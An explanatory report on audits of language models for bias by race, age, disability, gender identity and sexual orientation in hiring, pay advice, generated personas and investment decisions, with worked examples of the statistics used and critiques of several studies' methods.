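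Kitahara and Yamaguchi present this as a way to detect, before publication, advertisements that would deter minority applicants. The study had no human participants, though, and they caution that the scores don't predict how real job seekers behave. In Castilla and Rho's field experiment, gendered wording barely affected real job seekers, which supports that caution.

In 2024, Gaebler and colleagues avoided profiles with little detail by changing the names on real teaching applications. The models they tested also tended to rate minority applicants higher, even with each applicant's qualifications available. To check whether the setting explained this result, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rate applicants for a mostly White school district in West Virginia instead of the racially diverse one in Texas. Separately, they told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines. The pattern persisted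 in both cases.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), another correspondence experiment, tested 14 models on more than 24,000 paired postings each and reports a reversal between generations. GPT-3.5 favoured White candidates, while every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-3.5 leaned the other way in Gaebler and colleagues' study, so the task or the exact version of GPT-3.5 must matter as well as the model's generation.

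A favourable average for a racial group can also hide an unfavourable result for part of it. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, An and colleagues describe an experiment in which five models assessed about 361,000 invented CVs. The models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

### Age

Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, audited language models for age bias in targeted climate messages. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large wrote 50-word messages promoting either fossil fuels or clean energy to men or women in one of four age bands: 18–24, 25–44, 45–64, and 65 and over. One set of 48 messages varied only the energy source, gender and age band. A larger set of 1,320 also specified an American region and a theme, such as patriotism or health.

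One measure was the odds ratio, which compares how common a word is in two sets of text:

odds ratio = [(a + 1) ÷ (A − a + 1)] ÷ [(b + 1) ÷ (B − b + 1)]

Here a is the word's count in the first set, A is the total number of words counted in that set, and b and B are the same for the second set. Adding 1 avoids division by zero. If "driven" makes up 25 of 500 adjectives in messages to men and 10 of 600 in messages to women, the ratio is (26 ÷ 476) ÷ (11 ÷ 591) = 2.93. The paper uses this example but gives the result as 2.47. For age, Islam compared each band with the other three combined and counted words by category, such as warmth, energy and frailty.

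Islam concludes that models describe younger people as energetic and older people as warm and traditional, but the word counts are weak evidence for this. The energy list includes "young" and "youth", and the frailty list includes "old" and "senior", so a message that addresses its readers as young adults scores as energetic. The energy list also includes "power", which is hard to avoid in a message about energy supply. The counts also come from the small set, which has only four messages per age band from each model.

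The published ratios also contain an error. Warmth has a ratio above 1 in all four age bands for every model, and coldness has a ratio below 0.06 in all four, but a category can't be more common in every band than in the other three combined. Adding 1 to the counts can distort small samples, but not this much. The published warmth ratios also peak at ages 45–64, not among the over-65s as reported in the text. For GPT-4o, the ratio is 12.12 at ages 45–64 and 6.27 for the over-65s.

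For the larger set, Islam used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Like Nav's comparison of job traits, it measures similarity between embeddings. The test first calculates how much closer each word is to one list of reference words than to another:

association = average similarity to list A − average similarity to list B

It then compares the average association of two groups of words. Suppose the words most typical of messages to young adults have an average similarity of 0.30 to innovation words and 0.25 to tradition words, which gives an association of 0.05. If the words most typical of messages to over-65s have similarities of 0.26 and 0.29, their association is −0.03, and the difference between the two groups is 0.08. The standard version divides this difference by the standard deviation of all the associations, which gives an effect size much like Cohen's d. Islam's age lists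 contrasted innovation with tradition, and energy with experience.

The gender results show how this test can mislead. All 12 scores that Islam reports comparing messages to men with messages to women are in the stereotypical direction, from 0.004 to 0.218. But the words typical of Llama's messages to men include "man", "gentleman", "guy" and "dude", and those typical of its messages to women include "mother", "sister" and "lady". Embeddings place "mother" near family words regardless of the rest of the message, so the score partly reflects the embedding model's associations. An auditor can reduce this problem by removing every word that only names the audience, which for age would include "senior" and "grandchildren".

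A simpler count gave firmer results for gender. In all three models, messages to men had a higher ratio of words like "will" and "must" to words like "might" and "could". The differences are equivalent to a d of about 0.28 to 0.35, based on 220 messages per gender from each model. Age differences in persuasive style varied between models.

Targeted text also lacks an obvious standard of fairness. The prompts asked for messages tailored to an age band, so the user wanted the messages to differ somewhat. Mentioning retirement to 70-year-olds may be good targeting, but assuming they are frail is stereotyping. Counting words can't tell these apart unless someone decides beforehand which differences are acceptable.

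### Disability

Many employers ask applicants on a form whether they have a disability. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested whether the answer affects a language model's choice of candidate. They created three profiles with the same name, gender and race, differing only in the answer to the disability question: yes, no, or "I do not want to answer". The prompt said the candidates had similar qualifications and asked the model to choose one.

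This experiment used 320 first names and 16 occupations, from cashier to data scientist, in which disabled and non-disabled people have similar employment rates. Three versions of the prompt and a random order of profiles reduced the influence of wording and position. The experiment tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, and had about 102,000 samples.

In every occupation, all five models most often chose the candidate who reported no disability. Llama and Mistral were more likely to choose candidates who declined to answer than candidates who disclosed a disability, but GPT-4o-mini did the opposite. An applicant who doesn't know which model an employer uses therefore can't tell whether it is safer to disclose a disability or decline to answer.

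Kamruzzaman and Kim tested significance with chi-squared, which measures how far the choices depart from an even split. It grows with the number of choices, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean a large skew. With 100,000 choices, shares of 35, 33 and 32 per cent would give a value of about 140, which is overwhelming evidence of some preference. The values for the five models ranged from about 47,000 to 128,000, so the skew was clearly large. The paper shows the shares only in a chart.

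Forcing a model to choose between candidates can turn a slight preference into a large gap in selection rates. If a model rates one candidate very slightly higher and always picks that one, the selection rates are 100 per cent and zero. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* describes a study in which models preferred female names when choosing between two CVs but came close to parity when rating CVs one at a time. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study could declare ties between identical applications, and always did so. The disability experiment is therefore good evidence of the direction of the preference, but the effect might be much smaller for an employer who scores applicants separately.

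When the researchers asked for reasons, the models' answers often included the assumption that disabled candidates would need accommodations or adapt less well. One answer from Mistral praised a candidate for having "built a career without needing accommodations". A model's explanation doesn't prove what caused its choice, but this one would still be harmful if a recruiter read it.

Disability also changed the results for race. In a further experiment, all the candidates disclosed a disability and differed only in name and race. Gemma most often chose Hispanic candidates when the profiles didn't mention disability, but White candidates when they all did. Llama shifted from Asian to Black candidates. An auditor couldn't have predicted these results from separate audits of race and disability.

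An employer can avoid much of this risk by not giving the model the form, but that wouldn't help applicants whose CVs reveal a disability in other ways. Keita and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 ranked a CV lower when it included disability-related awards, even though awards would normally strengthen an application.

### Non-binary and transgender people

Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, asked four versions of ChatGPT what opening salary to propose for a recent graduate joining Google as a programme manager. They wrote the prompt from either the employee's or the employer's side and varied the graduate's pronouns, university and degree subject. Each version received 98,800 prompts. The table shows how much more or less the models recommended, on average, for "they" than for "he" or "she". Differences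 in brackets weren't statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

| ChatGPT version | Prompt written by | "They" compared with "he" | "They" compared with "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | Employee | −$1,124 | (−$276) |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | Employer | +$875 | +$1,206 |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | Employee | +$818 | +$1,601 |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | Employer | +$1,512 | +$1,174 |
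| GPT-4 Turbo | Employee | +$1,161 | +$2,484 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Employer | (+$141) | (+$273) |
| GPT-4o | Employee | (−$114) | +$695 |
| GPT-4o | Employer | (−$454) | −$1,005 |

Nine of the 11 significant differences favoured "they", but the amounts were small. Across all pronoun comparisons, the average gap was $1,060, or about 1 per cent of salary. The gap between versions of ChatGPT was much larger, with GPT-4o recommending about $20,000 more than GPT-4 Turbo for the same employee prompts.

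These figures don't directly measure how models treat non-binary people. "My pronouns are they/them" in the employee's prompt is a fairly clear signal that the person is non-binary, but "they" in the employer's prompt may only mean that the writer hasn't mentioned the person's gender.

Stating any pronouns also had an effect. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 recommended $3,118 more for "he/him", $2,335 more for "she/her" and $3,936 more for "they/them" than it did when the prompt had no pronoun sentence. An auditor who had compared only "they/them" with no pronouns would have attributed almost $4,000 to non-binary gender, when most of that difference came from including the sentence.

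Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, covered hiring as well as pay, though with models from 2023 and 2024. They put 25 gender-neutral names on 120 CVs and added "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)". Models generally rated the "they/them" candidates as the best qualified, but showed no consistent preference for or against hiring them. On pay, the smallest Llama 2 model and Mistral favoured men over non-binary candidates, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a larger Llama 2 model favoured non-binary candidates over men. The smallest Llama 2 model had the widest gap, with the share of above-average offers almost 16 percentage points higher for men.

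Mixed results from models are weak evidence of how people treat non-binary applicants. In German experiments reported in *gender.neutral@work.de*, Dörr, Ball and Vogel found hiring discrimination against non-binary applicants only in a large, diverse sample of participants. They think this helps explain why smaller convenience samples had given more positive results.

Neither pronoun audit measures how models treat transgender people, many of whom use "he" or "she". *Where Should I Study?* (2025) includes transgender users in a test of advice on university courses. Suggestions from Google's Gemma model matched transgender users' interests less closely than those of any other group, with an alignment score of 0.35. Transgender users who asked about computer science were more likely to receive suggestions such as social work. Bad advice at this stage could narrow the jobs a person later applies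 for, but the test doesn't show how a model would assess a transgender applicant's CV.

Comparing salary recommendations does not measure how a model portrays people. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), non-binary and transgender participants described ChatGPT's texts about non-binary people as condescending and stereotypical. One objected that job-related answers reduced a non-binary person's identity to a struggle over gender. Reader panels can detect this kind of representational harm.

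Automated scores for gender inclusivity depend heavily on what their designers treat as ideal. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) tested 22 models with 11 sets of pronouns, including newer ones such as "xe" and "ze". For two of their seven measures, they gave each model prompts such as "My friend is a doctor" and checked which pronouns it used next. A perfect score requires equal use of ten sets, so "xe" must be as common as "she". By their formula, a model that used only "he" and "she", equally often, would score 0.60 out of 1. The researchers excluded singular "they" from these two measures because models use it so often that it would skew the results. A model therefore gets no credit for using "they", which many people would consider the natural pronoun for someone whose gender is unknown.

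### What else a signal conveys

Ideally, a signal would tell the model about one trait and nothing else. None of the signals in these audits does that.

| Signal | Axes it can cover | What else it may convey |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Gender, race or ethnicity | Education, income, citizenship |
| Pronouns beside a name | Gender, including non-binary | That the candidate chose to state them |
| Stated label | Any | That the trait is relevant to the task |
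| Answer on a disclosure form | Any trait on the form | Willingness to disclose |
| Membership or award | Race, disability and others | Experience and achievement |

Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary for each version. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by about 1 to 3 per cent. But besides names, titles and pronouns, the male and female versions also differed in adjectives that people often use to describe each gender, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

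The researchers varied the descriptions independently of the name, title and pronouns on 300 CVs with four models. The masculine descriptions raised the estimate in every test. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only half the tests, where they explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap. An auditor who changed everything together would have attributed the whole gap to the candidate's gender.

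They also asked four models to identify the group each CV was meant to represent. The models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5 per cent of the time, but the Native American versions only 48 per cent and the White versions 8 per cent. They usually answered that they couldn't tell. If a model doesn't identify a candidate as White, a comparison between Black and White candidates is really between a candidate whose race is apparent and one whose race isn't. Kitahara and Yamaguchi's results for simulated job seekers fit this pattern, since the White label produced almost the same scores as no label.

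Stated labels avoid the recognition problem and work for every axis, but few CVs include a line such as "Race: Black". Labels also make the purpose of the test fairly obvious, and a model trained to avoid discrimination may respond differently to a label than to a name. A model that shows a small gap with labels may therefore show a larger one with subtler signals.

An auditor can't use names in place of labels for age or disability, and a gender-neutral name doesn't identify a candidate as non-binary, because most people with such names are men or women. A graduation year signals age more clearly, but someone who graduated in 1985 would normally have decades more experience than someone who graduated in 2015. If the auditor gives both the same experience, the older candidate has an unexplained gap, and a low score might reflect the gap instead of age.

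Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, controlled for wording. They compared a model's judgement of an advertisement for the searches "jobs for female" and "jobs for male", then repeated the test with "jobs for women". "Jobs for female" and "jobs for women" mean the same thing, so any difference between their results shows how much wording alone affects the model's judgement. An auditor testing for disability bias could similarly compare "I have a disability" with "I am disabled" before attributing a gap to disability.

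### Whether favouring a disadvantaged group is bias

Several of these audits found that models favoured women or racial minorities. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* treats this as unfair in the same way as favouring White men, because a screening tool should treat equally qualified people equally. Kitahara and Yamaguchi note that researchers disagree about whether such a preference is a bias or a corrective, but they count it as an audit finding because rules on adverse impact may apply whichever group is disadvantaged. The impact ratio would also flag a low selection rate for White applicants.

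Keita and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names reduced the rate of contact from employers by 2.1 percentage points. If human recruiters make the later decisions, a model that favours Black candidates by a similar amount might bring the final outcome closer to equality. Another argument for favouring Black candidates is that reaching the same qualifications despite discrimination suggests greater ability, in which case candidates with identical CVs aren't equally able.

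These arguments could justify a deliberate policy, but they are a poor defence of accidental preferences, which vary from model to model and were not set to match a known disadvantage. The preferences also don't consistently help the people who face discrimination. The models An and colleagues tested favoured women but scored Black men lower. Most of the models Kamruzzaman and Kim tested preferred women, but all of them preferred candidates without a disability. An auditor should therefore report the direction of every gap and judge it against equal treatment, unless the employer has set a different, lawful standard in advance.

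An instruction may not be enough to remove such a preference. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested prompts that explicitly forbade both discrimination against disadvantaged groups and "positive discrimination". According to Keita and colleagues, simple anti-bias prompts failed in this research once realistic context was added, and interview rates still differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

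## Invented personas across twelve models and five generations

An auditor can also ask a model to invent people and check which traits it combines. Designers, marketers and writers use language models to create personas, short profiles of fictional customers, users or characters. If a model makes most of its nurses women and most of its non-binary people graphic designers, those patterns can end up in product plans, training exercises and stories.

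In the Persona Brainstorm Audit, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from OpenAI and Mistral this way, covering ethnicity and sexual orientation as well as gender. They gave every model the same task, so their results can be compared across five generations of OpenAI's models.

### From free text to 16 scores

The researchers prompted each model for 20 "diverse" user profiles at a time. They collected 10,000 personas from each model, or 120,000 in total, then removed duplicates. Mistral-medium produced 2,060 duplicates and GPT-5 only three.

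The models described people in their own words, so the number of different labels varied enormously. The researchers used a language model to merge labels with similar meanings. For example, "secondary school" and "higher secondary" both became "high school".

| Trait | Different labels from GPT-3.5 | Different labels from GPT-5 | Categories after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 5 | 23 | 3 |
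| Ethnicity | 42 | 1,128 | 6 |
| Sexual orientation | 15 | 11 | 5 |
| Social class | 32 | 34 | 3 |
| Education | 100 | 689 | 5 |
| Occupation | 297 | 1,384 | 18 |
| Main interest | 374 | 1,501 | 15 |

The audit kept the 50 most frequent names across all the models. It then paired each of four identity traits (name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation) with each of four social traits (social class, education, occupation and main interest). For each model, it measured how strongly the two traits in each of the 16 pairings were associated.

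### Cramér's V

Cohen's d compares averages, so it doesn't work for categories such as occupations. Cao and colleagues used Cramér's V, which runs from 0, when two traits are unrelated, to 1, when the association is complete. The calculation starts with chi-squared, where the expected count in each cell is what it would be if the two traits were unrelated:

chi-squared = sum over all cells of (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

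V = √(chi-squared ÷ (n × k))

Here n is the number of personas, and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller, minus one. Suppose a model invents 100 men and 100 women with the following jobs:

| | Engineers | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 40 |
| Women | 40 | 60 |

If gender and job were unrelated, each cell would have 50 people. Each cell differs from that by 10, so it contributes 10² ÷ 50 = 2 to chi-squared, and the four cells add up to 8. With two rows and two columns, k is 1, so V = √(8 ÷ 200) = 0.2.

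The same V can indicate a different strength of association depending on the size of the table. The usual thresholds for a small, medium and large association are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, each divided by √k. A pharmacy study called *Use of Probiotics with Antibiotics* also applies them. When k is 3, the thresholds fall to about 0.06, 0.17 and 0.29.

Cao and colleagues therefore rescaled V to make the pairings comparable. Judging by their published scores, the conversion sets the small threshold to 0.33, the medium one to 0.66 and the large one to 1.0, and scales values between them proportionally. In a two-by-two table, a V of 0.2 is halfway between the small threshold (0.10) and the medium one (0.30), so it becomes about 0.50. Scores can exceed 1 when V is above the large threshold.

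The audit labels scores below 0.33 as low, up to 0.66 as medium, up to 1.0 as high, and above 1.0 as very high. These labels are a step more severe than the usual ones. The association between gender and job in the example is medium on the audit's scale but small by the usual convention. Scores just above 1.0, which the audit labels very high, are conventionally called large.

### Five generations of OpenAI models

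The average over all 16 pairings fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and then rose to its highest level with GPT-5. The table below gives the average of the four published scores for each identity trait.

| Model | Name | Gender | Ethnicity | Sexual orientation | All 16 pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.02 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.803 |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.707 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.678 |
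| GPT-4.1 | 1.11 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.838 |
| GPT-5 | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.06 | 0.75 | 0.950 |

The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o wasn't statistically significant, but both scored significantly lower than the other three. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the average for gender hardly changed while the averages for ethnicity and sexual orientation rose by more than half, so an audit limited to gender would have missed almost all of the increase.

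Smaller models didn't consistently score better or worse than larger ones. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of its family, averaged 0.707, well below GPT-5. But in the GPT-4.1 family, the largest model had the lowest average, and GPT-4.1 mini had the highest of all 12 models, at 0.969.

Individual stereotypes can weaken even when the average rises. Men made up 12 per cent of GPT-5's nurses, compared with 5 per cent of GPT-3.5's and 2 per cent of GPT-4o's. Someone who checked only this familiar example would conclude that GPT-5 was the least stereotyped of the three.

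The scores for names are the least reliable, because Cramér's V tends to overestimate associations when there are many categories and few cases. With 50 names, chance alone produces a V of roughly √(49 ÷ n). If only 2,000 of a model's personas had one of those names, V would be about 0.16, enough for a "very high" label even if names and occupations were unrelated. A model that invents more varied names would have fewer personas in this comparison, and so a larger error. The overall pattern doesn't depend on names, since the averages for the five generations without them are 0.73, 0.62, 0.62, 0.75 and 0.85.

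An earlier study, OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), changed only the user's name in otherwise identical requests and had GPT-4o judge whether differences between the responses reflected harmful stereotypes. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate of such stereotypes, and all the newer models stayed below 1 per cent on every task. In both audits, later models up to GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5. OpenAI published its results before it released GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, so they don't contradict the later rise in Cao and colleagues' scores. The tests also measure different things, since a model can treat its users alike and still invent stereotyped characters.

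Newer models have replaced all five generations. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, and recommends GPT-6 models instead. The audit offers no basis for predicting the GPT-6 models' scores, because the earlier trend changed direction. Cao and colleagues argue that companies should treat every model upgrade as a fairness risk and audit before and after it. OpenAI advises customers who are migrating to run typical requests on both models and compare outputs, latency and cost. Customers could add a bias audit at that point, while both models are still available.

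This comparison between generations also differs from re-testing the same model identifier later, which can detect changes the provider makes under that name.

### Jobs by sexual orientation and gender

All 12 models tended to give gay, lesbian and bisexual personas a narrower range of jobs than heterosexual ones. The models often gave these personas creative or design jobs, and most rarely made them engineers. Sexual orientation was less strongly associated with social class than with occupation, and every model's score for the association with class was low or medium.

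The GPT-5 family differed from earlier OpenAI models in how often it gave personas jobs in IT and software. The table shows the average share of each group in such jobs.

| Sexual orientation | GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 models | GPT-5 family |
|---|---|---|
| Gay | 9.5% | 22.3% |
| Lesbian | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| Bisexual | 8.2% | 26.0% |
| Heterosexual | 10.2% | 16.7% |

In the earlier models, lesbian personas were much less likely than heterosexual ones to work in IT, and gay and bisexual personas were slightly less likely. In the GPT-5 family, gay and bisexual personas were more likely to do so. These are averages, and related models differed widely. GPT-5 gave IT jobs to 22 per cent of lesbian and 16 per cent of gay personas, but GPT-5 mini gave them to 27 per cent of gay personas.

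Mistral's Ministral-3B and Mistral-small placed 24 and 21 per cent of lesbian personas in healthcare, respectively, while OpenAI's models had no strong peak in healthcare for any orientation. An auditor who knew only the results for OpenAI's models wouldn't think to check for this pattern in Mistral's.

Non-binary personas had the narrowest range of occupations. Mistral-medium put 57 per cent of them in creative and design jobs, and its two most common categories covered 72 per cent. GPT-5 mini put 41 per cent in IT and software. These concentrations are representational harms even though the jobs are well regarded, because they leave fewer non-binary personas in other jobs, such as teacher or electrician.

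The researchers also added up the differences between the percentage of men and the percentage of women who had each occupation. The total was 54 percentage points for GPT-4 and GPT-5 nano, the two most balanced models, and 90 for Mistral-medium. Half of this total is the share of one group that would have to change occupation to match the other, which was 27 per cent for GPT-4 and GPT-5 nano and 45 per cent for Mistral-medium.

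### What two separate axes can hide

Suppose a model invents 400 people, with 100 in each of the following groups, and makes some of them upper class.

| Group | Upper class | Not upper class |
|---|---|---|
| Gay men | 70 | 30 |
| Straight men | 30 | 70 |
| Lesbians | 30 | 70 |
| Straight women | 70 | 30 |

Half of the 200 men and half of the 200 women are upper class. So are half of the gay men and lesbians combined, and half of the straight people. V is therefore 0 for both gender and sexual orientation. If the auditor treats the four groups as a single trait with four values, each of the eight cells is 20 away from the expected 50. Chi-squared is 8 × (20² ÷ 50) = 64, and V is √(64 ÷ 400) = 0.4, which would count as high in the audit.

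Computer scientists call this problem fairness gerrymandering. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) warns against checking every group an auditor can define after seeing the results, because any imperfect system is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong. An auditor should therefore choose beforehand which intersections to test.

The choice of categories also affects what a single axis can reveal. Cao and colleagues counted "gay" and "lesbian" as separate sexual orientations, so their orientation axis contains some information about gender. In the example, 70 per cent of gay, 30 per cent of lesbian and 50 per cent of straight personas would be upper class, giving a V of 0.28 instead of 0.

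Cao and colleagues examined the social class that models assigned to personas with six combinations of gender and sexual orientation. Six of the 12 models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, often made bisexual men lower class, while gay and heterosexual men had a more even spread of classes. Most models made bisexual women predominantly middle class. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two others tended to make lesbians middle class and gay men upper class, but GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini reversed this pattern. Most models also made heterosexual men upper class more often than heterosexual women.

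These results show that a single score for bisexual people would combine two quite different portrayals. They are less precise than the results for separate axes because the researchers compared percentages in charts and did not report V for the combined groups. The size of the hidden disparity is therefore unclear, and small groups could also make the percentages unreliable.

### Asking for diversity

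The word "diverse" in the prompt makes V much harder to interpret. A model that writes 20 profiles in one response can balance them against each other, for example by following a male engineer with a female one, which would lower V. It could also fill each list with the same stock characters, such as a non-binary designer and a Hispanic nurse, which would raise V.

Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used a contrasting design in *Generating the Modal Worker*. They collected more than 1.5 million personas from four models, requesting one profile at a time for each of 41 American occupations and giving no instruction about diversity. The models rarely varied gender within an occupation. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium assigned the same gender to every persona, and GPT-4 assigned the same gender to 99 per cent of them.

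V for gender and occupation would be 1 if both genders appeared and every occupation had only one gender. Cao and colleagues' scores for GPT-4 and Mistral-medium correspond to a V of about 0.27 and 0.36. Part of the gap must come from other differences between the studies, such as the merging of occupations into 18 broad categories. Even so, Cao and colleagues' scores may greatly understate the stereotyping a user would see when asking for one persona at a time.

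Removing the word "diverse" wouldn't necessarily make the population realistic. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gave models only the answers to a personality test and asked them to invent a matching person. GPT-4o made 29 per cent of its personas non-binary, while the other models made almost all of theirs male or female.

### What a score of zero would mean

An audit based on Cramér's V treats no association between traits as the ideal, but many of these traits are associated in real life. According to the US labour statistics that van der Linden and colleagues used, women make up 20 per cent of software developers and 46 per cent of doctors. A model that invented 100 people in each job with these proportions would have a V of 0.28, and the audit would penalise it even though its proportions matched the statistics.

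That may be the right standard for some uses. A company writing a careers brochure might want gender to be unrelated to occupation, while a researcher simulating the workforce would want realistic proportions. Real proportions aren't a neutral standard either, because they may reflect existing inequality, as *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. The labour statistics also had no figures for some groups, so Van der Linden and colleagues had to leave out non-binary people and intersections such as Black women.

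V also doesn't show which groups a model favours, so an auditor needs to read the underlying tables. V would be equally high for a model that made nearly all its developers women and its truck drivers men, and for one that did the reverse. Van der Linden and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 made 85 per cent of its software developers women, compared with 20 per cent in the real workforce. Across all models, 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation had the opposite majority gender from the real workforce, and 20 of those shifted towards women.

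V also does not detect the near-absence of a group. Across the four models, Black workers' share averaged 9 percentage points below the real figure, and many occupations had almost no Black workers. If a model made 1 per cent of the workers in every occupation Black, occupation and race would be unrelated and V would be 0. The share of personas in each group is therefore worth reporting alongside V.

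### Merged categories, human judges and other prompts

Merging labels could affect the comparison between generations. GPT-5 used about 27 times as many ethnicity labels as GPT-3.5, so fitting its personas into six groups required many more decisions. Random mistakes would usually weaken an association, so GPT-5's true score could be even higher. Consistent choices could raise or lower the score. For example, whether a user-experience designer counts as "creative and design" or "IT and software" could change how strongly non-binary personas cluster in either field. Having a second model merge the same labels, or having people check a sample, would show how much the scores depend on these choices.

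Cao and colleagues tested whether people agreed with the scores. Nine evaluators looked at anonymised charts of jobs by gender for GPT-5 mini, which scored 1.134, and GPT-5 nano, which scored 0.779. All nine rated GPT-5 mini's bias exactly one point more severe on a four-point scale. This agreement is unlikely to be chance, but it covers only two models and one of the 16 pairings. Cao and colleagues also told the evaluators to look for clustering and variety of roles, which is close to what V measures. The result therefore supports V more as a measure of visible clustering than as a measure of harm.

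The researchers also repeated the audit on three GPT-5 and three Mistral models with samples of 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 personas. The results were very similar across sample sizes, and the severity labels stayed the same in 10 of the 16 pairings. An auditor could therefore save money by using 5,000 personas per model.

Changing the prompt made more difference, but neither of two variations produced a statistically significant improvement. In one, the researchers told the models to act as an expert in user research, and in the other they added an instruction to represent diversity and avoid stereotypes. The original prompt had already asked for diversity, so the second result doesn't show that asking for it is useless. The test also compared only six models in each pairing, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

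The expert role may even have made the scores worse. Cao and colleagues describe a test for a reduction in bias. If that test was one-sided, a p-value near 1 suggests that the scores rose rather than stayed the same, and five of the 16 p-values for the expert role were above 0.95.

The extra diversity instruction also changed which models looked least biased. For gender and occupation, the six models ranked in the same order at every sample size, a rank correlation of 1. With the extra instruction, the correlation with the original order was −0.03, meaning the two orders were almost unrelated. A company choosing the least biased model for its own persona tool would need to run the audit with its own prompt, because the published ranking might not apply.

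## Auditing the same models again after 13 months

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) compared different models, as the persona audit did, but also compared the same models at different times. In its test, language models played a venture capitalist deciding whether to fund a start-up and how much to give it. The study covers five providers and 248,400 calls (separate requests to a model) made in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

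By September 2026, Facchini could reach only one of the four original models under its old identifier. Google and Mistral had shut theirs down, and Together AI, which hosts other firms' models, had removed DeepSeek's from the service Facchini used.

Facchini distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the provider changes how it serves a model, for example by adding a safety filter, but keeps the model and its identifier. In product drift, the provider retires or replaces the model, or sends requests for its identifier to a different model.

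### One pitch and 216 founders

The prompt described a founder who had built an AI tool for learning languages, had a working prototype and some early users, and wanted money to expand. The model had to say in one line whether it would invest and, if so, how many euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied.

Facchini used a factorial design, which tests every combination of the chosen traits:

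2 genders × 6 origins × 3 names × 2 levels of university × 3 countries = 216 founders

The names suggested White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma origin. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua were the elite universities, and Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology were the others. For example, Molly Smith was a Harvard graduate in some prompts and a Utah graduate in others. Half the founders of every origin went to an elite university, so differences in education can't explain a gap between French and Roma founders.

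Each model assessed every founder 25 times, which makes 5,400 calls per run.

| Date | Models | Pitches | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |

The October round repeated the language-learning pitch and added five other businesses, such as bookkeeping software and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. The 2025 and 2026 prompt files for the original pitch are identical, so wording can't explain any change in its results.

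### Why 36 names limit the evidence

With 5,400 answers per run, even a small gap can look statistically certain. But only the names indicate gender and origin, and there are just 36 of them, six for each origin, so each name accounts for 150 answers. If a model favours "Pierre Thomas" for some reason unrelated to being French, all 150 answers will reflect that preference, and repeating the questions won't remove it.

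The results suggest preferences for individual names. In the 2025 run of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the average amounts for names of the same gender and origin had a standard deviation of €4,643, while random variation between answers alone would have produced about €2,677. Across the runs, leaving out one name changed some gaps between origins by up to 0.19 standard deviations.

Facchini therefore clustered the analysis by name, treating all the answers about one name as related. The p-values for single comparisons come from the wild cluster bootstrap. This method assumes there is no difference, randomly flips the signs of the residuals (the leftover errors), keeping those for each name together, and counts how often chance produces a difference as large as the observed one.

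A call-level analysis assumes every answer is independent and tests whether the model would treat these 36 names the same way if asked again. A name-level analysis tests whether the result would hold for other names of the same kind. The name-level test is essential for gender and origin, but it is conservative for education because each name appears with every university.

### GPT-4.1 a year later

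GPT-4.1 was the model still available under its old identifier, "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14". It funded every founder each time, so only the amounts could differ. The table shows the effect sizes (d), where positive values mean more money for the group named first. The last column gives the name-level p-value for the change between the two Septembers, corrected for nine comparisons.

| Comparison | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 | Corrected p |
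|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite vs other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.585 |
| Women vs men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 1.000 |
| French vs White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.131 |
| Han Chinese vs White American | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 0.790 |
| Kurdish vs White American | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.000 |
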